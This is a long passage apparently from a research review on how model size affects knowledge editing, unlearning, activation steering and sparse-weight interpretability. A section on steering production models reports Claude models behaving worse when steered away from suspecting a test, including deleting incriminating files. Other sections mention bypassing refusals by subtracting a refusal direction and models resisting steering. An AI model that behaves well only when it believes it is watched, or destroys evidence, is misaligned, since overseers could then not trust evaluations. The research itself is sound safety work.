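Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied edits in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether a model given a false fact will act on it, defend it and represent it internally as true. One of their 24 facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F.

Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Another language model writes about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the false fact were true. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. At roughly 500 tokens each, the synthetic documents total about 20 million tokens for a single fact, which makes this a far larger intervention than a ROME edit.

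AlphaEdit, a newer weight editor tested for comparison, confines its changes to directions in which the keys of preserved facts have almost no component. In principle, this should keep the overlap with those facts close to zero.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far the new fact spread by asking for things such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and a rough maintenance budget for its equipment. A model that had absorbed the false temperature should use it in all three. Models fine-tuned on documents usually did, but models edited with AlphaEdit did not. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and giving it more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

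AlphaEdit wasn't built for this kind of edit. Each implanted fact was a story several paragraphs long, and the researchers had to cut it into single sentences that each link a subject to an object. The result is good evidence that a recent weight editor can fail to spread a complicated change through a 70-billion-parameter model. It doesn't show how well AlphaEdit handles a simple correction in a model of that size, or how many such corrections the model could take.

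Variety in the documents accounted for most of the difference. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with the same number of paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the indirect ones.

Even training on varied documents didn't always produce a consistent belief. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when it was shown a text making the same claim and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. More plausible claims held up better, including when a second model argued against them in a debate.

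The comparison across sizes used six of the facts in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Belief in the false fact stayed flat with size on open questions, where it was already near the ceiling. It rose with size on multiple-choice questions and when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false versions. Within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which the researchers trained on synthetic conversations instead of documents, the largest model also showed the strongest belief.

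Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalize better from the same amount of fine-tuning data. They also point out a confound, which is that they developed the method on Llama 3 70B, the model that then scored highest. Some other families scored about 20% lower on two of the tests. But the flat or rising trend appears in families they didn't use to develop the method, so tuning the method on Llama probably isn't the whole explanation.

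The size comparison measured how well the edits worked, but not their main side effect, which was that fine-tuned models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data made such mentions less common. So did starting every synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model wasn't trained to predict, which seems to teach the model to raise the subject only after that marker. Even with both measures, the model mentioned implanted subjects somewhat more often than it did before fine-tuning. The belief scores don't show whether a larger model that believes a false fact more firmly would bring it up out of place more often or less often.

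Broader changes may be harder to spread. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, but note that many uses in AI safety would require larger systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about what is right. A model's character, for example, is much vaguer than a fact like a baking temperature, and the situations in which it should show are harder to list.

### Answers disappear while the knowledge stays

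Unlearning removes knowledge instead of replacing it, but it too can affect only the questions used to make the edit. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) checks this using 10,000 invented people. The researchers wrote biographies giving each person's birthday, employer and other details, and trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters on all the biographies. They also trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people. The models learned to answer similar questions about the other half with about 80% accuracy.

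The researchers then tried to remove one attribute, such as the employer, for a group of people, using only questions and answers. Their simplest method combined gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the correct answer less likely, with ordinary training on other people's answers to limit the damage. Afterwards they asked the questions again. They also gave the model the beginning of a biography and let it fill in the missing attribute.

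In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20%. The model retained more accuracy on the biographies, especially those that appeared ten times as often in training, where accuracy stayed about 20 points higher than on the rare ones. Accuracy also fell for people outside the targeted group, by 25% on questions and 10% on biographies.

With gradient ascent, larger models suppressed the unwanted answers more effectively and retained more of the biographies. SimNPO, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer but adjusts for its length, showed a similar trend. Training the 20-million-parameter model to reply "I don't know" barely affected its ability to complete the biographies, with accuracy never falling below 98%.

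Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure gets harder with size. Their result also means that larger models confined the change more tightly to the format used in training. This would be good locality if the biographies were meant to be kept, but the edit was meant to erase them. The result is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that an edit spread because the training documents were varied. Larger models may generalize well from varied training material and still learn a narrow rule from a narrow set of questions. Neither study varied model size and the range of training material together, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile their findings.

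All four models are tiny by current standards. Krishnan and colleagues also unlearned real facts from OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, and found that common facts were harder to remove than rare ones. This confirms the effect of frequency in a larger model, but they tested only one size of OLMo.

### Unlearning across the Qwen2.5 family

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, reached a more encouraging result with the Qwen2.5 family. They fine-tuned each model on all of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious people, and then tried to make it forget 10% of the examples.

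They compared SimNPO with their own method, MASC. At each position in an unwanted answer, MASC compares the original next token's score with the scores of the model's most likely alternatives. If the original is too far ahead, training lowers its score and raises the others. Training stops once few enough original tokens are still too far ahead, so the method doesn't need a fixed number of steps.

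Before unlearning, larger models had memorized more. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers matched the wording of the correct ones, and fitted a power law to the score, CN^α, where N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for paraphrased ones. Under these fits, a model with ten times as many parameters would score 1.86 times as high on the original questions and 1.29 times as high on the paraphrases. The fits can't hold for much larger models, because the maximum score is 1 and the 7-billion-parameter model was already close to that on the original questions.

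Those exponents describe learning, not unlearning. After unlearning, scores on forgotten material were in a similar range at every size, with both methods and both kinds of question. Scores on retained material rose with size. Di Gennaro and colleagues take this to mean that scale mainly helps a model retain what it should. But larger models may also have started with higher scores on that material. The drop in these scores during unlearning, compared across sizes, would measure the side effect better than the final scores do.

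This may not contradict Krishnan and colleagues' finding that larger models retained more, because the tests were different. They found the surviving knowledge by asking models to complete a biography, while both TOFU scores are based on questions, including paraphrased ones. Residual knowledge of the kind they found could grow with size in Qwen2.5 without affecting either TOFU score.

A model can score well after unlearning and still retain the knowledge it was meant to lose. Di Gennaro and colleagues also ran SimNPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorized text from the Harry Potter books. Its score for verbatim recall fell from 99.7 to 0. They then stored the weights at four-bit precision, a routine way to save memory that involves no further training, and the score rose to 71.3. With MASC, it stayed below 1. They tested only one model size, so the result doesn't show whether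 larger models retain more hidden knowledge, but it makes SimNPO's stable scores across the Qwen2.5 family less reassuring.

### The same number of edits, or the same share

Li and colleagues made the same number of edits to every model in the Pythia sweep, never more than 100, although the largest model has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the number of stored facts grows in proportion to parameters, ten edits to the 160M model change as large a share of its knowledge as 750 edits to the 12B model. MEMIT's flat results across the Pythia models are therefore compatible with larger models tolerating the same number of edits but a much smaller share of their knowledge being changed.

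The two unlearning studies have a similar limitation. Models of every size learned the same set of fictitious people, so larger models had more parameters per person. Developers usually train larger models on more data as well, which uses some of the extra capacity. It is not known whether a 210-million-parameter model trained on ten times as many biographies would behave like the 210-million-parameter model in the experiment or more like the 20-million-parameter one.

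The right way to compare models of different sizes depends on the purpose of the edit. Updating the name of a company's chief executive is one correction in any model, so the comparison should use the same number of edits for each. Removing everything a model knows about a dangerous field means removing more from a more capable model, because it knows more about the field. A comparison for that purpose should first measure what each model knows, then remove the same share from each, and use more than one kind of prompt to check what remains.

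## How steering changes with model size

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so damage can't build up from one edit to the next as it does with ROME. But while the steering vector is active, it can affect everything the model writes. Comparing model sizes is also difficult, because it isn't obvious what counts as equal steering strength in a small model and a large one.

### Making a steering vector

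Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gives a simple example: making a model answer "Paris" when the right answer is "London". Billa wrote 20 prompts for each answer, ran the model on all 40, and recorded the residual stream h at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean of h over the Paris prompts) − (mean of h over the London prompts)

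The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as asking about a place. To steer the model, a developer replaces h with h + αv at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt.

Billa did this at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, with α = 1, and the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13 changed nothing.

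Billa's explanation is that a vector of this kind works only where it already points towards the wanted token. The logit lens can test this by applying the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer and showing which token ranks highest. On five kinds of factual question, the lens never gave the right token in the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Here too, information was readable where editing didn't work. A trained classifier could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

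The best layer also depends on the behaviour. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a direction for refusing harmful requests was already effective at the middle layer. Researchers comparing model sizes therefore have to search for the best layer in each model. Otherwise, they may only measure how well one choice of layer suited each model.

### Measuring effect and damage

Billa measures the effect of steering as the rise in the target token's probability. To measure damage, Billa runs the steered model on 50 unrelated prompts and uses KL divergence to calculate how far its next-token probabilities have moved from their unsteered values. In Gemma-2-2B, steering from one continent to another raised the target's probability by 0.198, with a damage of 0.059. Steering between mammals and birds raised it by 0.132, with a damage of 0.010. The continent vector had 1.5 times the effect and about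 six times the damage. It was also about twice as long, and across 27 sets of prompts, damage rose with vector length, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

Longer answers need a different measure, usually scores from a second language model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used such scores to test steering for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. As they raised α, the target trait strengthened, peaked and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all their trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when they prompted for the behaviour instead. Comparing models at a single α could therefore measure one before the trait peaks and another after, and the resulting ranking would be weak evidence of which is easier to steer.

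Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that the damage occurs partly because a steering vector changes hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, and some of those changes make unhelpful tokens more likely. In one attention head of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, changing a single number raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while the better of two methods that steered the whole head reached 73.7%. The single number they changed was the best of the 32 they tried, so part of its lead may be luck. They also found numbers that lowered accuracy when changed, and adding two of those to a good combination made it worse.

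### Why the strength has to be rescaled

A transformer layer normalizes the residual stream before using it, so a push matters only in proportion to what is already there. Writing ‖v‖ for the length of a vector,

relative strength = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

If a typical entry of the residual stream vector h has size 1, then h has a length of about 32 in a model that is 1,024 numbers wide and about 64 in a model that is 4,096 wide. A steering vector of length 8 is 25% as long as h in the first model but only 12.5% as long in the second. A researcher who used the same vector length for both might conclude that the wider model is harder to steer, when the steering vector was only half as large relative to h.

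Depth also matters, because activations tend to get larger in later layers, as Feng and colleagues point out. Setting the steering coefficient to α = r‖h‖ / ‖v‖, where r is the chosen relative strength, h is the activation and v is the steering vector, corrects for differences in activation size across both models and layers. A raw difference of means already partly accounts for this, because it tends to be longer where activations are larger, but a vector with its length fixed at 1 does not.

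Even at equal relative strength, steering may damage some models more than others. The fairest test would be to raise α in each model until the damage is the same, then compare the effects. None of the size comparisons below does this.

### More steerable concepts in larger Pythia models

To compare models of different sizes, Billa built sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and "solid" or "liquid". Twenty-three of these sets, called concept families, work with the Pythia models.

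| Pythia model | Families that count as steerable | Average rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The number of families predicted to be steerable rises up to 2.8 billion parameters and then levels off. A family counts if the logit lens finds the right token for more than 10% of its prompts at some layer, whether or not steering then works. Even and odd numbers pass this threshold in Gemma-2-2B, with an accuracy of 26.5%, but steering raised the probability of the target by less than 0.01.

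The prediction also depends on how often the model answers correctly. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found the right token for 47 to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, depending on the kind of question, and for at most 17% of the prompts it got wrong. A larger model that answers more prompts correctly would therefore pass the threshold more often, even if its concepts were no easier to change.

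The measured effect, in the last column, gives weaker support for a size trend. It grows roughly 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest, as Billa notes, but the 410M model already reaches the highest value in the table, and there is no clear trend above that size. Billa doesn't report the damage at each size, so steering may still have done less damage in the larger models.

### Weaker results at 32 and 70 billion parameters

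In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared two OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. To produce examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, they steered the models towards toxicity, sycophancy, made-up facts and answers that contradict a source document. They computed the steering vectors in four ways, including the difference of means, each time from 128 pairs of contrasting examples. They added the vectors at every layer and had the models write up to 256 tokens.

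The text's overall score was the harmonic mean of its scores for the target behaviour, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it was low if any one of them was low. Four behaviours and four methods gave 16 comparisons between the 7B and 32B models. The 32B model scored lower in 14 of them. The 7B model was significantly better in 8, the 32B model was significantly better in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive.

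The main weakness of the comparison is that Deshpande and colleagues tried the same ten steering strengths (α from 0.1 to 1.0) in both models, without adapting them to the size of the activations. With the method that fixes the vector's length at 1, the larger model may have received a weaker push at each layer. But it also has more layers, and a vector is added at each one, so the net bias could favor either model.

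The 32B model's answers quickly became more alike as α increased, so the vectors were clearly affecting them. This counts against the explanation that the steering was simply too weak. The success score also measures how much of the bad behaviour appears in the steered text, without subtracting the amount present before steering. If the larger model made up fewer facts to begin with, the same increase would have left it with a lower score.

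Fourteen out of 16 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 16 comparisons involve the same two models. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold outside this model family.

Steering also had less effect in larger Llama 2 models. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered refusals in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their fitted curve gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 respectively, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable constants and could fit almost any three points, so it can't predict the effect in models larger than 70B.

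### Resistance to steering

A large model may also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they strengthened an SAE feature for an unrelated subject. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions as it answered the probability question. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the steering was still active.

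McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength α separately for each feature and model, so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. This makes their comparison fairer than one that uses the same α everywhere. A second model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of about 4,900 responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model made a second attempt in any of 7,892 responses.

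Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger these restarts, so the model doesn't need to detect the vector itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings steering had produced and gave them to the unsteered 70B model as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and then improved about 95% of the time. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases and improved about half the time.

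It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers kept steering the model while it continued from different openings. Its continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after a relevant passage, and 54.5 after its own correction, which was as long as the passage. Having relevant text to continue from accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model, and the researchers can't tell which from this experiment.

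They also looked for features involved in the correction by pairing the model's answers with the right and wrong questions, and found 26 whose activity differed. Setting all 26 to zero cut the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a 25% reduction, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features that were equally active left the recovery rate at 4.2%, slightly higher than before. On 20 new questions, ablating the chosen features reduced recovery by 30 to 45%.

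These controls are good evidence that the features contribute to self-correction. But most of the corrections remained, and about half of the 26 features were more active when the answer was on topic, so together they aren't a simple detector of off-topic answers.

The evidence about size is weaker because only one of the five models recovered often, and it differs from the others in training and architecture as well as size. The researchers also steered it at an earlier layer, about 41% of the way through the network, compared with 48 to 62% in the other models. They chose that layer after seeing it give clearer results, and they suggest that steering early may leave more of the network to correct the disturbance. A fair test would require steering every model at the same relative depth.

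Resistance to steering could protect a model from an attacker who can alter its activations. Billa made a small Llama model give advice on shoplifting by subtracting its refusal direction. A model that detected the odd start of its answer might go back to refusing. The same resistance could also undo a developer's attempt to make a model more honest. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

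This concern is still hypothetical, because McKenzie and colleagues only steered models towards irrelevant subjects. They left out more abstract features because models rarely detect that such steering is abnormal. Honesty and caution are fairly abstract, so steering towards them might not trigger resistance. If it did, prompting might reduce the resistance. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the researchers suggest that a prompt could also suppress the behaviour.

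### Steering a production model

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes steering a commercial model during safety testing. Anthropic put the model in 100 fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the situations it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether it would behave just as well if it didn't suspect it was being tested.

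The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Four were differences between contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. They then steered the model away from each vector in turn. They scaled the SAE features to a fixed multiple of the average norm of the residual stream, but tuned the strength by hand, because weak steering had no visible effect and strong steering made the model incoherent.

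Every vector made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. Some also made it start misbehaving, usually in 5% of situations or fewer and at most in 8 to 9%. Ten random SAE features of the same length caused no misbehaviour, so the increase wasn't just from disturbing the model. Misbehaviour rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

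It is unclear whether the misbehaviour was a proper consequence of the edit or a side effect. If the model had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test, removing that suspicion should change its behaviour, and the edit generalized correctly. But Anthropic notes that the vectors may also have contained something related to ethics, or that steering may have made the model reason less carefully. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual even for a model that misbehaves.

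The same kind of steering had a much stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training. The two versions differ in training but presumably not in size, so training alone can change how much steering affects behaviour. This makes comparisons between separately trained models harder to interpret.

Anthropic used the same general method on Claude Opus 4.6 and on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, the researchers added vectors at every layer and set the strength at 0.1 times the typical length of the activations in the middle layer, which was about as high as they could go before the model's output became strange. Their control vectors came from harmless contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Steering the model away from awareness of being tested made it somewhat more likely to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception,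 power-seeking and self-preservation.

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the results can't extend the trends in OLMo and Llama. But they show that steering with the difference in activations between contrasting prompts can still have a specific effect in a model far more capable than the open models above. Such tests are still needed, because Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Claude Mythos 5 also often showed signs of awareness of being evaluated, some of which did not appear in its text.

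### Whether both trends can be true

Larger models might be easier to steer because they represent more concepts cleanly, but also harder to steer because they compensate for disturbances. Together, these two tendencies would reconcile the results, but the evidence for each is thin. Billa's count of steerable families supports the first, although the measured effects don't clearly grow above 410 million parameters. Visible self-correction would fit the second, but it is too rare to explain much, since even Llama-3.3-70B recovered in fewer than 4% of responses.

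Models could also compensate for steering without any sign in the text. McKenzie and colleagues mention the Hydra effect, in which later layers make up for a deleted one, but they didn't measure whether this happens under steering. Ali and colleagues suggest instead that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it. If this only dilutes the vector, a larger α would overcome it. Active correction would be harder to overcome, because it might grow with α.

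The results may not conflict. Billa's Pythia models have at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the models in the other two comparisons start at 7 billion, so steering could improve up to about that size and get worse beyond it. Billa also measured the probability of a single token, so the model had no later tokens in which to recover, while Deshpande and colleagues scored whole passages. Finally, the Pythia models had no safety training, whereas the Llama 2 models were trained to refuse harmful requests.

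To separate these explanations, researchers would need one family of models, trained on the same data, with sizes both below and above 7 billion parameters. They would need to find the best layer to steer in each model and use only questions that all the models answer correctly. They could then compare the effects of steering at strengths that do equal damage, and track the resulting shift through the later layers. Because layers can represent the same concept in different directions, researchers should measure the shift at each layer along that layer's own difference of means.

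| What larger models do | Effect at equal damage | Shift remaining at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Need a larger α and nothing else | About the same | About the same |
| Represent concepts more cleanly | Larger | About the same |
| Correct for disturbances | Smaller | Smaller |
| Both represent concepts more cleanly and correct for disturbances | Could go either way | Smaller |

The effect alone can't identify the last case, because the two tendencies could cancel. Repeating the test before and after safety training, and on both single tokens and long answers, would show how much of the apparent size trend comes from differences in safety training and output length rather than from size.

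## Training with sparse weights

Hu and colleagues suggested trying knowledge editing in sparser models, but they measured only ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. They wanted models that people can understand, and hoped that giving each neuron only a few connections would reduce superposition. This sparsity could also make models easier to edit. If a behaviour depends on only a handful of connections, an editor has fewer places to change and can check the other connections there to see what else the change might affect.

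### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which they call channels. At each training step, the optimizer updates every weight, including those at zero. The training program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to be kept.

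Training starts with a dense model. The limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training and then stays fixed. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero, with the same fraction in every matrix. A separate rule leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer are more likely to stop working altogether.

The models also have a milder limit on activations. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, only the largest quarter of the activations survive. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since they switch whole blocks on and off but nearly all the weights inside a block are nonzero.)

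### Finding the circuit for a task

To see whether this produced simpler mechanisms, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or double quote. In another, it must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` comes next.

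For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit is made of nodes and the edges between them. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. Each node gets an on-off switch. A short training run adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The target loss on the task is 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

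### Closing a string

The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe completely. It uses one attention head. In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each position in the text (these are different from the MLP keys and values in earlier sections). Each position attends most to the positions whose keys match its query, and it receives a weighted average of their values.

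When the model has to close the string in `print("hello`, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token `("`. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The final token's query is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

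The diagram suggests several edits. Gao and colleagues didn't try any of them, so the results below are only what the circuit implies.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of the weight through which the head reads the quote type | Strings close with the wrong kind of quote |
| Fix the head's value at a positive number | Every string closes with a double quote |
| Fix the head's key at zero | The head averages over all earlier tokens, so the quote type becomes too faint to use |

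The first edit changes one number, whereas ROME adds a correction to an entire matrix. The edit might still have side effects, because the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes, but not all, keep the same meaning across the whole training set.

The edit might also do too little. The task includes only strings that open right after a parenthesis, because Python's other quotation marks get split into tokens in too many ways. A model with the first edit might therefore still close `x = "hello"` correctly.

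Harder tasks have more complicated circuits. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. The six channels at the centre of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Another 59 channels and neurons, which Gao and colleagues left out of their description, add 1,217 more, so an edit to this circuit could go wrong in many more ways than an edit to a simpler one.

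### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When the model's size was fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the model better. In the wider model, each neuron has fewer connections, and there are more possible places to put them.

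That is encouraging for editing larger models, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. So, as with fine-tuning, it matters how a model becomes more capable. Extra width helped, while extra data seems to have made the model more capable but its circuits less simple.

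The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software can't remove the whole gap, according to an appendix, because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training needs further computation, because finding out which zero weights should become nonzero again means computing updates for all of them.

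Gao and colleagues conclude that the method will probably never produce a frontier model directly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the method's inefficiency by either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding ways to train for interpretability with less compute.

### Whether a pruned circuit is what the model really uses

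An edit applies to the whole model, with no nodes pruned. A circuit is a useful guide to editing only if its parts do the same job in the whole model as they do after pruning.

Gao and colleagues checked this by switching off the circuit and leaving everything else running, and the model's performance on the task collapsed. They also predicted a failure from their account of the bracket circuit. If the model averages over the preceding text, a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the model closes one bracket too few. The unpruned model did make this mistake, which is good evidence that they understood the mechanism.

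A replication in February 2026 was less reassuring. Its author trained sparse models on simple stories, pruned them on three language tasks, and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The author then tried a nonsense version of a pronoun task, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, instead of "he" and "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time, although the original model had no reason to learn this rule. The sensible task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense rule was only slightly harder to find.

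Some nodes also changed their role. One was negative for women's names in the pruned model but positive for men's names in the original. Someone who relied on the pruned model to edit the original would expect the edit to affect the wrong set of names.

A third test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The author pruned the model using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, where a circuit can succeed by using either name. Many of the resulting circuits always failed when both people had the same gender. The original model chose correctly in such sentences 81% of the time, so it must have used a different mechanism.

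The author's conclusion is only about the pruning method, so we can infer little from it about whether sparse training is promising. In the replication, the author also switched nodes off by setting them to zero rather than to their average, because this gave smaller circuits, but now thinks the averages might have given more faithful ones. It's therefore unclear how badly the problem affects OpenAI's circuits, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

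Pruning can mislead because the effects of deleted nodes can cancel out. If one node raises the answer by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, so the circuit looks complete even though removing only one would change the answer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful description must survive the removal of any combination of its supposedly irrelevant parts, including combinations chosen to do harm. They doubt that circuits found with learned switches meet this standard, which is hard to meet even when a method trains for it. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into small components and trained the split to withstand harmful removals. After about 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's predictions had moved by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, they had moved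 by 40.2.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also found circuits that failed when tested by removal. They trained their own weight-sparse model with about 27 million nonzero weights and extracted circuits for four tasks. For two of the tasks, removing the circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it. However, they trained without the limit on activations and chose nodes by estimated importance instead of learned switches. Gao and colleagues got much larger circuits when they tried a version of this selection method, so the poor result may come from the method more than the model.

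### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single nonzero weight to zero in the full, unpruned model and record where in a large body of text the predictions change. A language model then examines those places and writes a short Python function meant to identify when the weight matters.

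Researchers test a function that describes when a weight matters by setting the weight to zero, then restoring it only where the function returns true. If the description is right, this should remove nearly all of the resulting increase in loss, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead should remove almost none. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the description was "the current token is `import` or `from`". Setting that weight to zero raised the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it only at those two tokens removed the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else removed none.

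A description counts as reliable if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect by both measures, applies to no more than half of the text, and still works on ten new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

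This supports sparse training independently of the pruning method. It is also close to what an editor needs to know about locality, because it shows where deleting a weight will and won't have an effect. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable description.

The remaining weights may have roles that a short function can't express. One weight in a circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the function used only the current token, and 0.83 when it also used the previous eight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out a more basic limit, which is that the descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. That may be enough to delete a weight safely, but choosing a new value for it would require knowing what it does.

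### Adding sparsity after pretraining

A cheaper option is to start from a finished dense model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for attention. They added a gate between every pair of positions in the text, which is either open or closed. For positions i and j, the chance that the gate is open is

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where q is the query, k is the key, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the gate is closed, no information passes. Further training then closes as many gates as it can while holding the loss at a chosen target. If the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and if it is above, the pressure eases.

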